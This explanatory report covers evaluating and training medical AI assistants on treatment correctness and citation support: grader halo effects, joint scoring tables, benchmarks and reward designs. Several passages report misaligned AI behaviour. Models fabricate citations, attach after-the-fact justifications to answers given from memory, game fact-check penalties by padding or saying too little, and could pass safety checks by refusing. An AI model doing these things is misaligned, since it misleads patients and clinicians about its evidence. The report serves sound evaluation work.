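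When a clinician asks the question, cited evidence should count for more than when a patient asks, provided the clinician has time to read it. A clinician can notice that a trial studied different patients, often knows facts about the patient that the assistant doesn't, and is answerable for the decision. Supporters of judging by clinical correctness would still want accuracy tested, since physicians also follow wrong advice that has convincing citations. Those who favor judging by evidence would expect even an assistant with a high benchmark score to show its sources.

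These cases overlap, and they can favour different criteria. The man choosing a treatment for prostate cancer is a patient, which favours judging the answer by its conclusion, but his question is contested, which favours judging it by its evidence. Neither a correct recommendation nor a list of real studies would be enough for him, because he needs accurate figures he can understand and probably a doctor to discuss them with.

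Someone also has to decide whether a question is settled or contested. In a benchmark, physicians can label each question before any model answers it, though they will sometimes disagree. In everyday use, the assistant has to make that judgement itself. If it mistakes a contested question for a settled one, it may recommend a single treatment and leave out the evidence that would have shown the patient there was a choice.

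## Scoring the two separately

The treatment advice and the cited evidence each need an independent score, however much weight an evaluator gives them. A grader may be lenient about the citations after marking the advice correct, or suspicious of the advice after finding an invented trial. Evaluators can guard against this by keeping the two judgements separate until both are final. They can then count how often each combination of scores occurs.

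### A procedure for evaluators

1. Before any model answers, choose the questions, name the reference standard and its date, and decide how many questions the study needs.
2. Collect the answers and make a copy of each without its citations. Remove links, reference lists, journal names and phrases such as "according to the 2026 guideline", along with anything that identifies the model.
3. Give these copies to clinicians, who grade each conclusion against the reference standard. They also mark the key claims, meaning those on which the recommendation depends.
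4. Give each claim and its cited source to different graders, who see neither the reference answer nor the conclusion's grade. They judge only whether the source exists and states the claim.
5. Ask other clinicians whether the sources for the key claims are adequate for this patient's decision.
6. Have a second grader repeat at least a sample of each task, and report how well the graders agreed on each score.
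7. Once all the grades are final, match them up by answer and publish the joint table.

When removing citations, the evaluator can leave in phrases such as "a large trial" if the sentence wouldn't make sense without them, since they don't reveal whether the trial is real. Someone who does no grading should check that the edits haven't changed the advice.

The citation graders can't be fully blind either. A claim such as "statins prevent second heart attacks" reveals the advice, and a doctor will know it is right. Mixing claims from many answers helps, because each grader then sees a claim and its source rather than an argument leading to a recommendation. The graders also need to be told to set aside what they know about medicine.

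*LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (November 2026) describes MedGuard, a set of models that check medical answers for errors and other risks. In one test, models judged proposed answers in 1,706 items and could search a medical knowledge base first. Three LLM judges then assessed how each model had used the evidence it found. The judges didn't see the correct answers or know which model they were grading, and their prompt told them not to use their own medical knowledge.

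An example in the same document shows why it helps to withhold the answer. An assistant recommended a statin to someone with an LDL cholesterol of 195 mg/dL and cited guidance from the US Preventive Services Task Force, which doesn't cover people with LDL above 190 mg/dL. The advice was probably right anyway, since other guidelines generally recommend statins at such high levels. A grader who knew this might easily have accepted a citation that didn't support the advice.

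MedGuard also instructed its judges not to assess whether a source was reliable. This keeps their task simple, but someone else has to judge whether the sources are adequate.

### The halo effect

In 1920, the psychologist Edward Thorndike noticed that army officers' ratings of their men's intelligence, physique, leadership and character were too closely correlated to be credible. The officers seemed to let their general impression of each man influence every rating, which psychologists call the halo effect.

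In an evaluation of treatment answers, a halo effect would make correctness and citation support look more closely linked than they are. It would hide the answers that separate scoring is meant to find, such as good advice with bad sources. It may have affected the CORA study, in which the physicians who judged the citations were also answering the questions.

LLM judges show the halo effect too. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models score 977 Brazilian student essays on five skills. Even after Sunkavalli adjusted for each essay's overall quality and each judge's harshness, a judge's scores for different skills had an average correlation of 0.26, where 0 would mean no halo. When six of the cheaper models scored each skill in a separate request, the typical correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16.

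That last test was exploratory, and marking essays is different from checking medical citations. But scoring evidence and correctness in separate requests is an easy precaution, because it keeps the first verdict out of the model's input when it gives the second. Human graders need the same precaution, since Sunkavalli found no credible evidence that the models' halo effect was worse than trained people's.

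### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement between graders can be high by chance when most citations are good. If two graders each pass 90% of citations at random, they will agree 82% of the time. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) warns that raw agreement can greatly overstate consistency when one verdict dominates. Evaluators should therefore also report a measure that corrects for chance, such as Cohen's kappa, which would be 0 for these two graders.

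Researchers should also report each grader's average score. Sunkavalli's judges all correlated similarly with the human scores, but their average scores differed by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. Updating a judge can also shift its average. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5, so researchers who changed judges halfway through a study could mistake the drop for a difference between assistants.

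The MedGuard judges also differed widely. For the largest model before its extra training, one judge found that 49.0% of answers used the evidence consistently and had enough support from it, another found 38.4%, and a third found 29.8%. These totals don't show how often the judges agreed about the same answer, so a study should report both the totals and that agreement.

Agreement between LLM judges is also weak evidence that they are right. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared automated graders on nine sets of material that people had already graded, including chatbot replies from HealthBench. On one set of assistant replies, four graders had an average agreement of 0.66 with one another but only 0.31 with the human ratings, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Some of that gap may be because the human raters had worked from different instructions.

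The graders also made the same mistakes. One grader, Jev, is a cheap model that returns probabilities instead of written verdicts. On Jev's most confident errors, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, whereas they would have done so 50.3% of the time if their errors had been independent. The main findings were the same whether the language models read the whole rubric at once or one criterion at a time. Scoring each criterion in a separate request may therefore reduce a halo effect without making the judge more accurate.

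An evaluator who sends a human expert only the cases where the LLM judges disagree would miss these shared mistakes. The expert should also check a random sample of the cases where the judges agree.

LLM judges should also be unrelated to the model under test, where possible. Of the three MedGuard judges, one had generated training examples for MedGuard's evidence checks, and another belonged to the same model family as the models under test. The third, which was unrelated, gave the trained models lower scores than the other two did, though it still rated them well above the untrained ones.

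### Which claims and citations to count

An answer about statins might say that they prevent second heart attacks and that the first statin went on sale in 1987. If the source for the date is wrong, the advice is no less sound. A useful test for a key claim is whether the advice, or a reasonable patient's choice, would change if the claim were false. By this test, the week in which a pregnant woman should start aspirin is a key claim.

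The clinicians should mark the key claims before anyone checks the sources, because they may be tempted to call a claim unimportant after its citation has failed. An answer then counts as supported if its sources support every key claim. MedGuard's judges similarly record an inconsistency only if it materially affects the final judgement.

Requiring support for every claim, rather than only the key ones, can change the results greatly. If sources support 95% of an assistant's claims and the failures are scattered at random, there is a 60% chance that all the claims in a ten-claim answer are supported. If only three of those claims are key, there is an 86% chance that all three are supported. Evaluators should publish the figure for all claims as well as the one for key claims. They should also count every fabricated reference, since even one for a side remark can discredit good advice.

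The citation graders also need separate labels for different failures. The main ones are a missing citation, a source the grader can't open, a source that doesn't exist, and a real source that contradicts the claim or doesn't state it. A fabricated citation is worse than a missing one because it leads readers to think the claim has a source. An assistant that says it found no trial of adrenaline for anaphylaxis shouldn't get the same mark as one that invents a trial.

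In the MedGuard results, one judge found that only 13.8% of the smallest model's answers used the evidence consistently and had enough support before training, compared with 67.8% afterwards. But before training, the model often answered without searching, so the judge could assess its use of evidence in only 22.1% of answers, compared with 87.7% after training. Among the answers the judge could assess, 62% passed before training and 77% passed afterwards. This comparison is rough because the two groups contain different questions, but most of the improvement seems to come from the judge having evidence to assess in more answers, rather than from the model using evidence better.

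### Why the joint table matters

Suppose two assistants, A and B, answer the same 200 treatment questions, and each gives 160 correct conclusions and 140 supported answers. A study that published only these totals, or a weighted sum of them, would show a tie.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and supported | 136 | 104 |
| Correct but unsupported | 24 | 56 |
| Supported but wrong | 4 | 36 |
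| Wrong and unsupported | 36 | 4 |
| **Supported answers that are correct** | **136 of 140 (97%)** | **104 of 140 (74%)** |
| **Unsupported answers that are correct** | **24 of 60 (40%)** | **56 of 60 (93%)** |

A user might open the sources, follow the answer if they support it, and otherwise ask a doctor. This user would follow 4 of A's 40 wrong answers and 36 of B's 40, so checking the sources catches 90% of A's wrong answers but only 10% of B's. The user would also take 56 correct answers from B to the doctor.

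Users of assistant B would do better to trust the answers whose citations fail, but they would be unlikely to think of doing so. The two assistants are equally good for someone who follows every answer without checking, because each gives 40 wrong answers.

Assistant A's pattern could arise if it is usually right when it finds a good source and guesses when it doesn't. Its developers should improve its search or have it say when it finds nothing. Assistant B's pattern could arise if it answers familiar questions correctly from memory, with careless references, but on harder questions accurately repeats sources that are outdated or about different patients. Its developers should work on how it chooses and applies its sources.

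The totals alone are little help in working out how much an assistant's correct answers overlap with its supported ones. If 160 of 200 answers are correct and 140 are supported, anywhere from 100 to 140 could be both. If correctness and support were unrelated, about 112 would be both.

A halo effect would also distort the table. If the same people had graded both parts of B's answers, convincing citations might have led them to mark a third of the 36 wrong conclusions as correct. The share of supported answers marked correct would then have been 83% instead of 74%, and B would have looked safer than it is.

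The table should also divide the unsupported answers by type, because B would be a worse assistant if its 56 correct but unsupported answers cited invented trials than if they cited nothing. Evaluators can publish the grades for each answer so that readers can work out such details.

These rates also assume that users judge whether citations support an answer as accurately as the citation graders did. Someone who only glances at the list of references would accept some answers that the graders failed.

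### How many questions the small cells need

Two hundred questions are plenty to tell A from B, but too few to measure precisely how often A's supported answers are wrong, which is its most deceptive failure. Of A's 140 supported answers, 4 (2.9%) were wrong, with a 95% interval of about 1% to 7%. To measure a rate this low to within about one percentage point, an evaluator would need roughly 1,070 supported answers, or about 1,500 questions if 70% of answers are supported.

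Comparing two good assistants also takes many questions. An evaluator would need about 750 supported answers from each assistant to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 3% and 6% in those answers. If a study of 200 questions found no errors among 140 supported answers, the true error rate for supported answers could still plausibly be as high as 2%.

The figures for unsupported answers are based on even fewer cases. A's 40% comes from 60 answers, and its interval runs from about 29% to 53%. An assistant with better citations would give fewer unsupported answers to study, which is partly why the periodontology exam study had such wide intervals.

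Grading mistakes can greatly inflate the count in a small cell. If the clinicians wrongly failed 5% of A's 136 correct and supported answers, about 7 would move into the "supported but wrong" cell, which should contain only 4. A second clinician should therefore recheck every answer in that cell, and a random sample from the larger cells to find wrong answers that were graded as correct. This clinician shouldn't know which cell an answer came from.

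An evaluator can find more of these failures by adding questions that tend to cause them, such as questions about treatments whose guidelines recently changed. The results for those questions need their own table, because including them in the main one would exaggerate how often the failures happen in ordinary use. Repeating a question many times helps less, since an assistant that misreads a guideline once is likely to misread it again.

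### Earlier tools and guidelines

Some older instruments combine both kinds of quality into one score. DISCERN, which British researchers published in 1999, is a questionnaire for judging written information about treatments. It has 16 questions, each scored from 1 to 5. One is whether the text makes its sources clear, and another is whether it describes the risks of each treatment. Researchers often add up or average the scores, so a text that names its sources but omits the risks can get the same overall score as one that does the reverse.

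DISCERN also doesn't require raters to check that the sources exist, so an answer that clearly lists invented trials could get full marks for stating its sources. Its developers didn't design it to measure accuracy.

Warren, Edmonds and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt matters*, show that chatbot answers can score well on DISCERN even when many of their citations are bad. They asked four chatbots, including ChatGPT with GPT-3.5, about Peyronie's disease, in which scar tissue bends the penis. With a prompt designed to improve the answers, the average DISCERN score was 4.6 out of 5. But when two other reviewers checked the 254 citations in those answers, only 108 were appropriate, and 101 were to sources that didn't exist. The chatbots date from 2023 and 2024, so these numbers are weak evidence about current ones.

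An early benchmark that reported correctness and citation quality side by side was ALCE, which Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*. It uses general questions, not medical ones. In one part, many questions have more than one right answer. For example, the United States broke away from Britain in 1776 or 1783, depending on whether one counts the declaration of independence or the peace treaty. Correctness is the share of the expected answers that appear in the text. To measure citation quality, a language model checks whether the cited passages support each sentence. These are some of the results for a 2023 version of ChatGPT:

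| How ChatGPT answered | Correctness | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|
| It read five passages and cited them as it wrote | 40.4 | 73.6 |
| It did the same four times, and a program kept the answer with the best citations | 40.2 | 84.8 |
| It read summaries of ten passages | 43.3 | 68.9 |
| It answered from memory, and a program added citations | 38.3 | 26.7 |

From the correctness scores alone, answering from memory would seem nearly as good as reading the passages. The other rows show that citations can improve without the answers becoming more correct, and can get worse even as correctness improves.

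Gao and colleagues also tested whether a shortcut could earn high scores. Copying the first two sentences of the top search result and citing that result earned almost perfect citation scores but low correctness scores, because those sentences left out too many of the expected answers.

ALCE has limits as a model for medical evaluations. As *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) points out, it checks whole sentences instead of single claims. The columns above are also averages, so they don't show whether the correct answers were the well-cited ones.

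The main reporting standard for studies of chatbots' health advice is CHART, published in *Reporting Guideline for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (CHART Collaborative, 2025). Its developers consulted 531 people, including clinicians, researchers and patients. The developers had reviewed 137 earlier studies, and fewer than 40% reported basic details such as the search date and the number of prompts.

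CHART asks researchers to define their reference standard, describe the graders and say whether those graders knew which chatbot they were assessing. Researchers should also explain how they chose the sample size, describe how wrong answers differed from the standard, and report any that were potentially harmful. These details cover much of what a reader needs to interpret a correctness score.

The CHART checklist has no item on whether citations exist or support the answer. It covers whether graders knew the chatbot's identity, but not whether they knew the answer's other grades. It also doesn't include a joint table of the two grades, so a study could comply with every item and still report assistants A and B as equal. Researchers who follow CHART could fill these gaps by also reporting the citation grades, what each group of graders could see, and the number of answers in each cell of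 the joint table.

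## Combining the scores in rankings and in training

Separate scores show where an assistant fails, but some uses need a single number. A hospital that wants to buy one assistant has to rank the candidates, and a developer has to choose which version to release. Training usually needs a single number too. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to the same question, a program gives each a score called the reward, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Because training makes the whole answer more or less likely, the developer has to decide how much the advice and the citations each count toward the reward.

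The simplest way to combine the scores is a weighted sum, which multiplies each score by a weight that reflects its importance and adds the results. A high score on one measure can then make up for a low one on the other, as with HealthBench's points. The main alternative is a gate, which gives no credit on one measure unless the answer passes the other.

How the scores are combined can change a ranking. The two assistants in the 200-question example tie under any weighted sum. A gate that credits only answers that are both correct and supported gives assistant A 68% and assistant B 52%. But every other answer scores zero, so an assistant with 136 correct and supported answers and 64 wrong but well-cited ones would also score 68%.

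### Earlier gates

*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) used a gate of this kind before today's chatbots existed. Its dataset contains 185,445 claims built from Wikipedia, and a system had to label each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. A "supported" or "refuted" label counted only if the system also found the right sentences as evidence. The researchers' own system labelled 50.91% of claims correctly but scored 31.87% under this rule.

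*The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) describes the competition that followed. One entry had the seventh-best label accuracy, 57.32%, but came 22nd of 24 because it seldom found the evidence. The rule also had a loophole, because a third of the test claims had "not enough information" as the right label and needed no evidence. A program that always gave that label would have scored 33.33%, ahead of eight of the 23 teams. A medical benchmark would have the same loophole if "ask your doctor" needed no citation and counted as correct for many questions.

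In *KILT*, Petroni, Piktus and colleagues (2020) applied a gate to 11 datasets because they wanted systems to "explain their output with proper evidence, not simply answer". A system earned points only if it ranked the right Wikipedia pages first. One system answered 71.27% of a set of trivia questions correctly but scored 38.13% with the gate. Some of that drop is probably unfair, since other pages may contain the same facts. When the evidence check wrongly fails an answer, the answer loses all its credit under a gate but only part of it under a weighted sum. Petroni and colleagues also point out that the evidence could come from a different system than the answer, so passing the gate doesn't show that a system used its evidence.

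### Rewarding correct answers alone

*MedAgent-R1* (Chen, Zhang and Cai, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to search guidelines, drug information and PubMed, summarise the evidence with citations, and then answer. The model first learned from worked examples, then continued training with a reward that depended only on whether its answers were correct, regardless of the evidence.

Average accuracy on four sets of medical questions rose from 69.6% to 74.6%. But on a sample of 800 questions, the share of claims that had no citation or whose cited documents didn't support them rose from 16.5% to 31.8%. This share is called the "fabrication rate", but it doesn't measure invented sources. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to answer from memory and add justifications afterwards.

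A combined score hid the problem. GPT-5.5 rated the answers from 0 to 5 on five qualities, and the average rose:

| Quality | Before reinforcement learning | Reward for correct answers alone | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical correctness | 3.78 | 4.38 | 4.35 |
| Relevance | 3.55 | 3.85 | 4.18 |
| Internal consistency | 3.42 | 4.20 | 4.42 |
| Support from cited evidence | 3.25 | 2.82 | 4.55 |
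| Avoiding overclaiming | 3.10 | 3.00 | 4.40 |
| **Average** | **3.42** | **3.65** | **4.38** |

With the reward for correct answers alone, the scores for support and overclaiming fell, but the other three scores rose by more. Modest changes to the weights wouldn't have revealed the decline, because the combined score would have fallen only if support and overclaiming together had more than two-thirds of the weight.

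The researchers give the example of a 62-year-old man with newly diagnosed type 2 diabetes who had a heart attack two years earlier. The model correctly recommended metformin with empagliflozin, but it stated from memory that empagliflozin had reduced major cardiovascular events by 38% in a trial. The trial showed a 14% reduction in those events, and the 38% was the reduction in cardiovascular deaths. A reward for the right answer gives this response full marks even though it exaggerates the drug's benefit.

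### The gated reward

Chen and colleagues then trained the model with a different reward:

reward = (accuracy × gate) + (0.2 × search relevance) + (0.5 × support) − (0.1 × search use)

- **Accuracy** is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
- **Support** depends on a small language model that estimates how likely it is that a cited document entails each claim. If every claim scores above 0.7, support is the average of the scores. If any claim falls short or has no citation, support is −0.5.
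- **The gate** is 1 if support is positive and 0 otherwise, so a correct answer with one unsupported claim gets no credit for accuracy.
- **Search relevance** is the share of searches that returned relevant text.
- **Search use** is the number of searches divided by eight, up to a maximum of 1. It discourages the model from piling up documents until one happens to support a claim.

Every claim has to pass because in an average, good claims could offset a bad one. *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers* (2026) found a similar problem when training models on medical questions and scoring each reasoning step. When the reward was the average step score, it rose almost to its maximum while accuracy fell 0.9 points below the untrained model's. The model could raise the average by adding good steps without fixing its weakest ones. When the reward was the lowest step score, accuracy rose by 8.5 points.

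Without any reward for support, the model's fabrication rate was 28.5%. The rate was 12.8% with a weighted sum that included this reward, and 4.7% when the researchers also used the gate. The weighted sum therefore achieved most of the improvement. Accuracy was about 75% in all three cases (75.1% with the gated reward).

GPT-5.5 did the final scoring and played no part in the reward, which makes it less likely that the model scored well just by exploiting flaws in the checker used in training. Two physicians also checked 300 claims and found a similar gap between the gated model and the one rewarded only for correct answers.

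The gated model depended more on its search results than the model rewarded for correct answers alone. When the researchers replaced the retrieved documents with ones about other questions, the gated model's accuracy fell by 16.6 points to 58.5%, while the other model's fell by 5.2 points to 69.4%. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the gated model uses the documents it retrieves. This dependence also makes the gated model less accurate than the other when the search fails, and medical searches often return irrelevant passages.

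### A weighted reward for diagnoses

*EvidenceRL* (Tamo, Lu and colleagues, 2026) combines its scores in a weighted sum. Its medical test covers cardiac diagnosis from intensive care records, not treatment advice with cited studies. Each model read a patient's record and gave five ranked diagnoses with reasons. A diagnosis counted as "grounded" if the record supported its reasons. A small language model compared those reasons with one part of the record at a time, and the strongest agreement or contradiction became a grounding score between −1 and 1.

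The reward has three parts:

reward = format + correctness + (2 × grounding)

Format is 1 if the answer has the required structure. Correctness and rescaled grounding each range from 0 to 1, so the maximum combined score is 4.

Tamo and colleagues sort predictions into six cells. The table shows the results for Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest model they tested. The reward ranges follow from the formula, assuming the format is valid and all the scored diagnoses in an answer fall in the same cell. Some percentages are calculated from the paper's totals.

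| Diagnosis | What the record does | Researchers' name | Reward | Before training | Trained on grounding alone | Trained on the full reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Supports the reasons | Evidence-based | 3.5 to 4 | 31.8% | 37.9% | 61.6% |
| Correct | Neither clearly | Weakly supported | 2.5 to 3.5 | 5.9% | 4.6% | 5.4% |
| Correct | Contradicts the reasons | Lucky guess | 2 to 2.5 | 6.2% | 3.6% | 3.4% |
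| Wrong | Supports the reasons | Grounded error | 2.5 to 3 | 33.9% | 39.2% | 24.0% |
| Wrong | Neither clearly | Unsupported error | 1.5 to 2.5 | 10.6% | 6.8% | 3.2% |
| Wrong | Contradicts the reasons | Hallucination | 1 to 1.5 | 11.6% | 7.9% | 2.4% |

Before training, "lucky guesses" made up 6% to 26% of all predictions and 14% to 42% of correct ones across the eight models. The checker may have been wrong to find contradictions in some of these. One model diagnosed a heart attack and cited the patient's troponin level and an abnormal stress test, both in the record, but received a grounding score of −0.35.

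Training on grounding alone raised the share of correct diagnoses only from 43.9% to 46.1%, and grounded errors became more common. With the full reward, 70.4% of diagnoses were correct and grounded errors fell. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because the training on grounding alone used answers from eight different models, while the full reward scored the model's own answers.

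The full reward also made grounding a better sign of correctness. Before training, 48% of grounded diagnoses were correct, compared with 72% afterwards. The trained model made far fewer errors, but they were harder to spot because 81% of its wrong diagnoses were grounded, compared with 60% of the original model's. A doctor who rejected every ungrounded diagnosis would have caught 40% of the original model's errors but only 19% of the trained model's.

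Rewarding only correct diagnoses also improved grounding here, unlike in the MedAgent-R1 experiment, probably because a model has to read a patient's record to diagnose them but can answer many exam questions from memory.

### When a wrong answer earns more than a right one

Both rewards give a wrong, grounded answer a higher score than a correct, ungrounded one. The table leaves out MedAgent-R1's two search terms, which together add between −0.1 and 0.2 and can't change the order of the scores under the gated reward. The EvidenceRL scores are for cases where the record either fully supports the reasons or fully contradicts them.

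| Answer | MedAgent-R1 | MedAgent-R1 without the gate | EvidenceRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and grounded | 1.35 to 1.5 | 1.35 to 1.5 | 4 |
| Wrong but grounded | 0.35 to 0.5 | 0.35 to 0.5 | 3 |
| Correct but ungrounded | −0.25 | 0.75 | 2 |
| Wrong and ungrounded | −0.25 | −0.25 | 1 |

MedAgent-R1 adds half of an answer's support score to its accuracy score, but a gate removes the accuracy point from a correct answer that contains an unsupported claim. That answer has a support score of −0.5, so its total is −0.25. A wrong answer with good support has a support score between 0.7 and 1, so its total is between 0.35 and 0.5. Without the gate, the correct answer would score 0.75, more than the wrong one.

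EvidenceRL's weights produce the same order. A wrong diagnosis whose reasons are supported by the record gets 1 for format, 0 for correctness and 2 for grounding, a total of 3. A correct diagnosis whose reasons are contradicted by the record gets 1 + 1 + 0 = 2. If the record neither supports nor contradicts the reasons, the correct diagnosis gets 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, which ties with the wrong one.

This order can be reasonable in training, where no patient follows the answers. A model that learns to read the evidence may do better on new questions than one that learns to guess. The highest reward still goes to answers that are both correct and grounded, and accuracy rose in both experiments.

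The order matters most for questions that the model seldom answers both correctly and with grounding. Suppose it writes eight answers, four correct but ungrounded and four wrong but grounded. With EvidenceRL's rewards, the average is 2.5. The wrong answers score above that, so training makes them more likely. If four of the eight are instead both correct and grounded, with two of each other type, the average is 3.25. Both of the other types score below that, so training discourages them. The risk is therefore greatest where the sources are misleading, since following them may lead to the wrong answer every time.

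Other developers put correctness first:

- *MedUPS* (2026), which trains models on uncommon medical cases, uses a weighted sum with a maximum of 14 points. Correctness is worth up to 6 and grounding up to 4, so a correct, ungrounded answer beats a wrong, grounded one. The researchers did not test other weights.
- *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning, reverses the gate. Grounding earns nothing if the answer is completely wrong, and earns more as the answer improves.
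- *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?* (2026) multiplies a score based mainly on correctness by a factor for how well the evidence supports the claims. If the checker marks nearly every claim as neutral, the factor stays at about 1 and the evidence has almost no effect.

*Baichuan-M3* (2026), which describes a Chinese medical model, also puts answer quality first. It warns that if the reward simply subtracts a penalty for false claims, a model can reduce the penalty by padding its answer with true but unimportant statements or by saying too little to be wrong. The paper's reward therefore applies almost no penalty until an answer scores about 0.75 out of 1 on a rubric, and nearly the full penalty above 0.95.

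That gate can discourage improvement. Suppose a fifth of an answer's claims, weighted by importance, fail the fact check. Baichuan-M3's formula gives the answer about 0.78 if its rubric score is 0.8, but only about 0.72 if it is 0.9, because the penalty grows faster than the score.

There is little direct evidence on which weights work best. *CAREAgent* (2026), which trains a model to write clinical orders, compared three weightings of its answer and reasoning scores. Giving the answer twice the weight of the reasoning worked best on all three test sets. Reversing those weights lowered the answer score by 0.8 to 4.2 points, but equal weights lowered it by about as much. The reasoning score also doesn't measure cited evidence.

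### Ranking assistants by safety

An order that helps a model learn can be dangerous in a ranking, because people will follow the advice of whichever assistant comes first. Suppose that assistants C and D each answer 100 treatment questions:

| | Assistant C | Assistant D |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and supported | 70 | 75 |
| Correct but unsupported | 30 | 0 |
| Dangerous but supported | 0 | 25 |
| **Score with an evidence gate** | **70%** | **75%** |
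| **Average with EvidenceRL's rewards** | **3.40** | **3.75** |
| **Correct conclusions** | **100%** | **75%** |

The evidence gate and EvidenceRL's weights both rank D first, although a quarter of its advice is dangerous. MedAgent-R1's reward would also rank it first. In the statin example, these rewards would score the "no" that cites the dialysis trial higher than the "yes" that cites the invented one.

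Tamo and colleagues themselves warn that well-cited reasoning can look authoritative when its conclusion is wrong. A safety ranking should therefore fail any answer with a dangerous conclusion, whatever evidence it cites, and compare evidence scores only among the answers that pass. C would then rank first, and its low evidence score would show its developers what to fix.

Even this rule isn't enough if the ranking averages over all the questions. An assistant with one potentially fatal answer in 100 would score 99%, ahead of one with three harmless mistakes. The ranking should therefore set a maximum rate of dangerous answers and exclude any assistant that exceeds it. Failing to recommend an urgently needed treatment should count as dangerous too. Otherwise, an assistant could pass the safety check by refusing to answer.
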